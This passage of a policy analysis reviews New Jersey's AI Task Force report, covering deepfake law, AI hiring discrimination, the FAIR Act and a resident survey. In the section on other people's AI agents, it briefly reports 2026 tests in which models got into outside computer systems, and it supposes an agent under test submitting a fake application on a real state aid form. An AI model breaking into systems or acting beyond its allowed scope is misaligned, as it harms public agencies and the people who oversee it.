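The fear that privacy law would lag behind AI surveillance ranked first in "AI and You", the Task Force's online exercise for workers. Murphy's office announced the exercise on July 24, 2024, in *Murphy Administration Seeks NJ Worker Input on Generative AI*. Participants could add their own ideas and vote as often as they liked, according to the New Jersey Office of Innovation's *AI and You* (2024). They made nearly 68,000 choices, an average of about 31 per person, but a few people could have made hundreds.

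The exercise was also anonymous, as the Citizens Foundation's *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024) notes, and open to anyone who found the page. A high rank means only that participants tended to choose a statement over the statements shown beside it, so the ranking cannot show what share of workers feared surveillance.

Still, the NJDPA's limited scope supports the participants' worry. The Act protects residents acting as individuals or household members and excludes anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". An employee whose company uses AI to score her typing speed therefore can't use the Act to opt out. The safety group did not mention this limit when it described the law.

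### Deepfakes and the Westfield case

The Task Force's report covered deepfakes used in fraud, elections and sexual images. A criminal might imitate someone's voice on the phone, or send employees a fake video in which their chief executive asks them to transfer money. An office rule that employees must call the executive back on a known number before paying probably helps more against this kind of fraud than detection software.

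On election and sexual deepfakes, the group mainly surveyed other states' laws, and it made some errors. It listed Washington among states that had "introduced bills" on election deepfakes, though its footnote cites a law already in Washington's code. It cited a Texas election law as an example of action against sexual deepfakes. It also described three new California laws on election deepfakes without mentioning that a federal judge had blocked most of one the month before, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, because it likely violated the First Amendment. The judge struck that law down in 2025.

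The New Jersey case on its list was at Westfield High School, where students used AI in 2023 to make explicit images of classmates. Francesca Mani, one of the victims, began campaigning for a law. According to WHYY's *Creating and sharing deceptive AI-generated media is now a crime*, she said she had been told that the person responsible received only a short suspension because no law covered such images.

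The Task Force noted that a pending New Jersey bill would make harmful deepfakes a crime. It did not name the bill, but the description fits A3540, which had passed the Assembly in June 2024 and reached the Senate in September (LegiScan, *NJ A3540*). None of the Task Force's 19 recommendations deals specifically with deepfakes, perhaps because it saw no need to act with a bill that far along.

Murphy signed the bill on April 2, 2025, with Mani present. The New Jersey Governor's Office credited her advocacy in *Governor Murphy Signs Bipartisan Legislation Establishing Civil and Criminal Penalties* (2025).

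### What the 2025 law punishes

The law, *P.L. 2025, Chapter 40*, covers recordings, images and documents that realistically show a person saying, doing or writing something they did not. Making one is a third-degree crime if the purpose is to attempt or further another crime or offense, or if the maker knows that someone else will use it that way. Requesting, sharing or using one for such a purpose is also a third-degree crime. The maximum prison term is five years, as Fortune's *Creating and sharing deepfakes through tools such as OpenAI* (2025) reported, and the fine can reach $30,000. Knowingly or recklessly passing on an illegal deepfake without the criminal purpose is a lesser, fourth-degree crime.

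A victim can sue without waiting for a conviction. The court can award compensation for actual losses, with a minimum of $1,000 for each knowing or reckless violation, plus legal fees.

The law exempts content that a reasonable viewer would recognize as satire, criticism, news reporting or research. It also largely exempts online platforms, AI developers and media that only sell advertising space. Its criminal penalties apply only to individuals, so the law poses little legal risk to a company whose app makes fake nudes.

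Some of these limits date from March 2025, when Murphy conditionally vetoed the bill, sending it back for changes. Government Technology's *New Jersey Governor Signs Law Criminalizing Deepfakes* mentions this veto. The earlier version would have made it a third-degree crime to share a deepfake that a person "reasonably should know" was illegal. Murphy's version requires knowledge or recklessness and lowers the grade of the crime. He also exempted anything that a reasonable viewer would not believe was real, and allowed people to show a deepfake to a school administrator, lawyer or relative in order to report it.

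The deepfake law still faces a free-speech objection because the purpose behind a deepfake can be any "crime or offense", including harassment, which is normally a petty offense in New Jersey with a maximum of 30 days in jail. A cruel fake video of a neighbor could therefore bring a far heavier sentence than the same insult in writing. The satire exception should protect most political mockery, but speakers have to guess how a jury will think a reasonable viewer would understand the video.

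Requiring a link to another crime probably makes New Jersey's law easier to defend in court than California's, but it also makes the law weaker against election deepfakes. A convincing video of a candidate saying something she never said is not a crime under this law unless prosecutors can tie it to another offense.

That is easier in a case like Westfield, because the law's list of underlying offenses includes cyber-harassment and endangering the welfare of children. But students who make such images are usually minors, so a family court would normally handle the case, and the five-year term would rarely apply. The right to sue may be more useful to many victims. The state does not seem to have published figures on prosecutions under the law, so its deterrent effect is hard to judge.

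The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 now fills part of the gap by making it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Prosecutors don't have to link the image to another crime, though for a fake of an adult they must show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

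Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement addresses a complaint in the Task Force's survey that images often stay online too long for a law to help the victim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the deadline would push platforms to delete lawful material after false complaints. That is a real drawback, but two days is already a long time for a student whose classmates are sharing the image.

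### False health information

Chatbots can also spread falsehoods unintentionally. The safety group cited the National Eating Disorders Association, whose chatbot gave users advice that encouraged disordered eating. It also warned that faulty AI systems could mislead people about symptoms and treatments. In the same chapter, the group suggested that AI-assisted counseling chatbots might help people who can't afford or reach a therapist, but it called for more research first.

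The deepfake laws don't help here, because nobody has faked an image or planned a crime. The group relied on testing, good data and teaching users how to phrase their prompts, but prompt training is poor protection for someone in a crisis. A health agency would be safer with a chatbot that only retrieves approved pages and passes questions about a person's own symptoms to a nurse.

### Other people's AI agents

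The report covers AI tools that the state runs itself and criminals who attack state systems. It does not address what happens when someone else's AI agent uses a government website in a way nobody intended.

In the OpenAI and Anthropic tests that went wrong in 2026, models got into outside computer systems. An agent could also cause trouble for a government website without breaking in. Suppose a company is testing how well its agent fills in online forms, and the agent finds New Jersey's real heating aid form instead of a practice copy. It could submit an application for a person who doesn't exist. An employee who processes applications would waste time on it, and the company might not notice the mistake for weeks.

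Zero-trust architecture offers little protection here, because a public form has to accept submissions from strangers. The heating office could confirm an applicant's identity before acting on a form, limit how many forms one source can send, and give AI companies a contact for reporting mistakes quickly. Blocking all automated visitors would go too far, because the heating applicant might want an AI agent to fill in the form for her. For someone who is blind or reads little English, that could be the easiest way to apply.

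## Equal access, bias and discrimination

The equity group aimed to bring the benefits of AI to underserved communities and to stop AI from discriminating against them. Five of its six recommendations mainly serve the first aim. The sixth, for civil rights guidance, is the only one that deals directly with discrimination, though the fourth also supports research on bias.

Expanding access can conflict with preventing bias. If a district gives every child an AI reading tutor that often misunderstands children with a Spanish accent, wider access will harm more of those children.

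### Proposals for wider access

Most of the access proposals concern schools. Students would get AI clubs, hackathons and short courses, with scholarships and extra resources for poorer districts. Parents would get workshops, online guides and notices about how schools use AI, though schools would decide whether parents could opt out. For teachers, the group proposed regular training, a vetted list of tools, and sample rules on plagiarism and student data like those in North Carolina and Oregon.

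Adults could take courses online or at libraries and community centers. Using libraries is cheap and easy to defend because they already have computers and serve people without internet at home. The group also recognized that, besides a computer, people need affordable broadband, some training and tools that suit them.

The group wanted the state to fund minority-serving institutions, such as historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions, and to involve them in AI projects from the start. One of its examples was a Princeton fund for joint research with five historically Black universities, none of which is in New Jersey. That partnership may be valuable, but it does little for students at minority-serving colleges in Newark or Jersey City.

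Under the task force's proposal, founders from underrepresented groups would get money, mentors and places in business incubators. The task force argued that diverse teams are the most likely to understand their own communities' problems. A blind founder, for example, would probably notice sooner than most that an app doesn't work with a screen reader. But someone still has to test the finished product, whoever founded the company. The state would also have to set eligibility rules carefully, because courts review programs that select people by race far more strictly than programs for people with disabilities.

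### Should children start early?

The group wanted students to use AI tools "early in education", but it also wrote that young children need hands-on learning and contact with other people, and that the few AI tools available to them mostly offered visuals and games. Its evidence for older students was also thin, because it mostly cited the makers' own websites for products that tutor students, prepare them for exams or grade their work. A stronger example was Georgia State University, where software flags students who may drop out, but people give most of the help, including counselors who can offer tutoring or financial help.

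Better evidence is now available but scarce. A Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers, about 3 percent, could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students tended to learn more from AI that explained ideas or set practice questions than from AI that did the work for them, but neither kind helped consistently.

In September 2026 New York City, the largest US school district, announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles, the second largest, announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York's ban covers the age group that New Jersey's Task Force wanted to reach, but these decisions don't prove that AI harms learning.

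The best argument for introducing chatbots early in public schools is fairness. If schools wait, children of well-off parents will still have chatbots at home and someone to teach them. That would matter a great deal if early use gave children a lasting advantage, but the Stanford findings give little reason to expect one.

New Jersey could teach young children what AI is and why it makes mistakes, and save the tutoring programs for older students. The lessons for young children don't require a chatbot. Schools could test the older students without the software to see what they had learned. The state's grants already cover both teaching with AI and teaching about it, according to the New Jersey School Boards Association.

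The association welcomed the Task Force's work. Its executive director, Timothy Purnell, was excited about AI in classrooms, mental health and counseling, but stressed the "critical role of human presence alongside AI". That condition is sensible but expensive to meet, and a district may want a counseling chatbot precisely because it can't afford another counselor.

### A hiring tool under New Jersey law

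New Jersey's main civil rights statute, the Law Against Discrimination (LAD), prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, religion, disability and other characteristics in employment, housing, credit, contracting and places open to the public. Employers already use AI in ways that can violate the LAD. In a Rutgers survey of New Jersey employers, 63 percent used at least one AI tool to recruit or choose staff, and 47 percent agreed that such tools might lead to unfair outcomes.

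A hospital that set its AI résumé screener to reject women would commit disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic. It would also break the law if it screened by a close stand-in for sex, such as membership in a women's professional society. In a similar case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle federal claims that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

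Now suppose the hospital ignores sex, but the software marks down anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Of the 200 men and 200 women who apply, it passes 120 men and 80 women, perhaps because more of the women took time off to care for children. This could be disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others. Women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate, and federal guidelines generally treat anything below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact.

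The disparity alone doesn't settle the case. In an employment case there are three steps:

1. A rejected applicant has to identify the practice and show that it caused the disparity.
2. The hospital then has to prove that the practice is necessary for a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest". It needs real evidence, such as records showing that clerks with gaps make more billing errors.
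3. Even if the hospital proves this, the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve the same interest, such as a short billing test.

In housing cases, the landlord has to prove that no such alternative exists. The Division on Civil Rights, the state agency that enforces the LAD, defended this difference partly by saying that landlords have lawyers in 90 percent of eviction cases and renters in less than 10 percent.

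The rejected clerk has a practical problem even before the first step, because she can't see the other 399 applications and may not know that software was used to evaluate hers.

### Can bias be harmless?

The equity group distinguished "impactful" bias, which affects decisions, from "non-impactful" bias, which distorts information but may not directly harm anyone. In its example, a system's training data has a skewed gender distribution. The group wrote that if the system doesn't use that imbalance to make predictions, it "cannot cause direct harm".

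This is true only if the skewed data has no effect on the output, and leaving gender out of the predictions doesn't guarantee that. If the hospital's software learned from the résumés of past clerks who were nearly all men, it may be worse at judging women's résumés even if it never sees an applicant's sex. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) describes a similar real case. Hospitals used a tool to decide which patients needed extra care, and its training data did not explicitly include race. The tool predicted future spending as a measure of health risk. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money was spent on them than on white patients with similar needs, and the tool underestimated how ill they were.

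Biased information from software can also affect a decision even when a person makes it. If a chatbot describes a woman's career as "supportive" and a man's as "strategic", a manager who reads the summaries may choose the man.

The group's distinction still helps agencies set priorities, since a biased hiring score is more urgent than a biased stock photo. But an agency has to test the results for different groups of people before it can call a bias harmless.

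### Guidance already on its way

The Task Force asked the Division on Civil Rights to explain how civil rights law applies to AI in hiring, housing, credit, contracting and public accommodations. About eight weeks later, the Division published guidance that covers everything on the Task Force's list, including reasonable accommodations. For example, an employer that uses software to test typing speed may have to make an exception for an applicant whose disability requires an unusual keyboard, if the software can't measure typing on it.

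The Task Force probably deserves little credit for this. The Attorney General, whose department includes the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights, was a Task Force member, and eight weeks is a short time to research and write such a document. The guidance cites the Task Force once, in a footnote on AI's potential to reduce bias. The Division had also proposed its *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2024) five months before the Task Force reported.

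The guidance creates no new duties. Its most useful point for employers is that they can be liable for a discriminatory tool even if another company built it and they don't understand how it works. According to *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026), the Division repeated in March 2026 that employers are responsible for their vendors' tools.

The formal rules took effect on December 15, 2025. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025), they hold résumé-screening software, programs that filter applicants by the hours they can work, and video analysis to the same test as human decisions. The ACLU of New Jersey welcomed the rules' coverage of policing and prisons.

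The ACLU and the State Bar Association also won a change that affects the hospital example. The first draft required an alternative to be "equally effective", so the hospital could have argued that paying someone to read every résumé with a gap was slower and therefore didn't count. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) explains that the Division removed those words because an alternative may count even if it is somewhat less efficient or more costly.

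The New Jersey Bankers Association objected that the Division had not adequately considered the rules' cost to small firms and lenders. The state's Business and Industry Association and others feared that the rules set a tougher standard than the familiar "business necessity". Insurers argued that the LAD doesn't cover them. The Division replied that the rules only wrote down existing law and that their standard was functionally the same as business necessity.

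That reply is mostly convincing, since New Jersey courts have recognized disparate impact for decades. But it doesn't fully address the concern of a small employer that buys a tool in good faith. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor noted that "reasonable steps" to comply are not a complete defense if they fail to prevent or reduce the discrimination. Although the employer can't inspect the vendor's model, it can count how many men and women pass each month. Counting costs little and would reveal the hospital's problem.

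The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission no longer pursues disparate-impact cases, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate Impact Rules* (2025). That makes New Jersey's rules more important, because they rest on state law and the rejected clerk can still use them.

### Notice, appeal and assessment

The LAD gives the clerk a remedy after she has suffered discrimination. It doesn't require the hospital to tell her that it used AI, explain the rejection or let her appeal to a person. The Task Force described other states' laws that do more, but did not recommend that New Jersey impose any of their requirements on businesses.

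Colorado's 2024 law was the broadest. Companies using AI for important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance would have had to take care to prevent discrimination and assess their systems every year. People would have had the right to appeal adverse decisions and correct wrong data. The state delayed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the required assessments but keeps notice, correction and human review. These would help the clerk most, because she could learn about the software and ask someone to look at her résumé again.

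A 2023 Connecticut law requires a central department to continually assess the AI systems that state agencies use, to ensure that none discriminates unlawfully. New Jersey's Task Force did not assign this task to any office. Connecticut has since extended its privacy law to companies' automated decisions. From July 2026, people there can question the results of some important decisions of this kind and ask for the reasons.

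Duties like these work only if companies can't easily avoid them. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law applies only when a tool largely replaces human judgment, and employers can decide that theirs doesn't. A New Jersey law should cover any tool that ranks or rejects applicants, whoever makes the final choice.

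The ACLU of New Jersey has pressed for similar openness from government, including through its Automated Injustice project on public agencies' use of automated decisions. It also supported the defendant in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a robbery case in which police had used facial recognition to identify a suspect. A state appeals court ruled that the defendant was entitled to information about the software, including its error rates. The ruling helps people charged with crimes get such information from prosecutors, a route that isn't available to people who lose a benefit.

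### The bills of autumn 2026

The FAIR Act would give workers and benefit applicants some of these protections. When Wowkanech launched the AFL-CIO's campaign for the act, he said that "no one should be fired by a robot" (Gelman, 2026, *Not Fired by a Robot*). He also said that AI can make work safer and more productive.

Brodner (2026), in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, described the main provisions of the Assembly version, A4981:

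- Employers would need "meaningful human oversight" of employment decisions that involve AI, and workers could challenge decisions against them.
- They could not track workers off duty, make them install monitoring software on their own devices, or punish them for missing a quota they had never been told about.
- They would have to get an independent assessment of monitoring and decision systems before using them, and give workers and unions written notice.
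- People affected by automated decisions on public benefits would get similar protections.

The bill addresses the fear of surveillance, which ranked first in the Task Force's worker exercise. It would also let an applicant for heating aid challenge the decision if a tool wrongly screened her out. The LAD would help her only if the tool's errors fell more heavily on a protected group, and people who have just lost a job are not a protected group.

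Some of the bill's wording is weaker than the slogan. An employer could still fire someone on software's advice if a manager meaningfully reviewed that advice. The bill would also forbid punishing workers based "solely" on data from tools such as keystroke loggers, but an employer could get around this by citing a second, minor reason. Lawmakers could address this by requiring the employer to show that it would have made the same decision without the data.

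The campaign's statistics also need some care. FAIR Act NJ (2026), its website, states that a third of New Jerseyans must use AI at their jobs. The text below that claim puts the figure at nearly a third of *employed* New Jerseyans, which is a much smaller number of people.

On November 16 an Assembly committee heard competing testimony from unions and businesses on the bill but did not vote. The Business and Industry Association raised a concern for small firms against Macurdy's bills, and that concern is fair here too. If 500 small shops use the same scheduling app, it would be wasteful for each to buy its own assessment. The vendor could pay for one and share it, while each shop tracked its own results.

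The committee did advance three other bills, on AI in insurance claims, tenant screening and mortgage lending. The insurance bill could be especially useful because insurers dispute that the LAD applies to them. All four bills still need votes in both houses.

### What residents said

The equity group commissioned a survey of 1,307 New Jersey adults, which Rutgers pollsters conducted in September 2024. Of those who answered, 70.2 percent said it was very important to have the option of dealing with a human instead of AI, and 21.3 percent said it was somewhat important. The survey also found that 60.6 percent had little or no trust in AI to make ethical, unbiased decisions, and 63.6 percent expected it to eliminate more jobs than it created.

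The group nevertheless concluded that residents were "ready to embrace" AI's benefits while mindful of its challenges. Some answers support this. About half of residents thought AI would help students' learning more than hurt it, while 29.5 percent expected more harm. Residents may also trust AI's information more than the printed figures suggest. The percentages for the four answers to that question add up to only 73.5, and two are identical at 29.3, so the group may have copied one into the wrong place. The breakdown by race is consistent with about 36 percent of residents having little or no trust, which would leave a majority with at least a fair amount.

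But people can welcome a homework tutor and still object to software that judges their job or benefit application. The survey better supports another of the group's conclusions, that residents are likely to favor projects that balance automation with human contact.

The statewide totals also need correcting because Black residents made up nearly a quarter of the sample, about twice their share of the state's adults. The pollsters oversampled them to report their views reliably. Pollsters normally give an oversampled group less weight when they calculate a statewide total, but the appendix describes no weighting.

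| Group | Share of sample | Approximate share of adults | Very concerned about discrimination | Little or no trust in AI's ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 46.4% | 54% | 10.6% | 67.3% |
| Black | 23.6% | 12% | 28.3% | 53.3% |
| Hispanic | 18.8% | 20% | 19.2% | 58.2% |
| Asian | 8.9% | 10% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

The group reported that 16.8 percent of all respondents were very concerned that AI would lead to discrimination against them within five years. Combining the four groups of respondents by their shares of the sample gives 16.9 percent, so the published total is almost certainly unweighted. Weighting them by their shares of the population instead lowers the total to about 15 percent. The same correction raises distrust of AI's ethics from 60.6 to about 62 percent. Neither change is large, and a full correction would also adjust for age, sex and education.

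Black respondents to the survey were nearly three times as likely as white respondents to be very concerned about discrimination, a gap far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Yet they were also more willing than white respondents to trust AI to make decisions ethically. Perhaps some of them were comparing AI with the people who make such decisions now, though the survey had no question about this.
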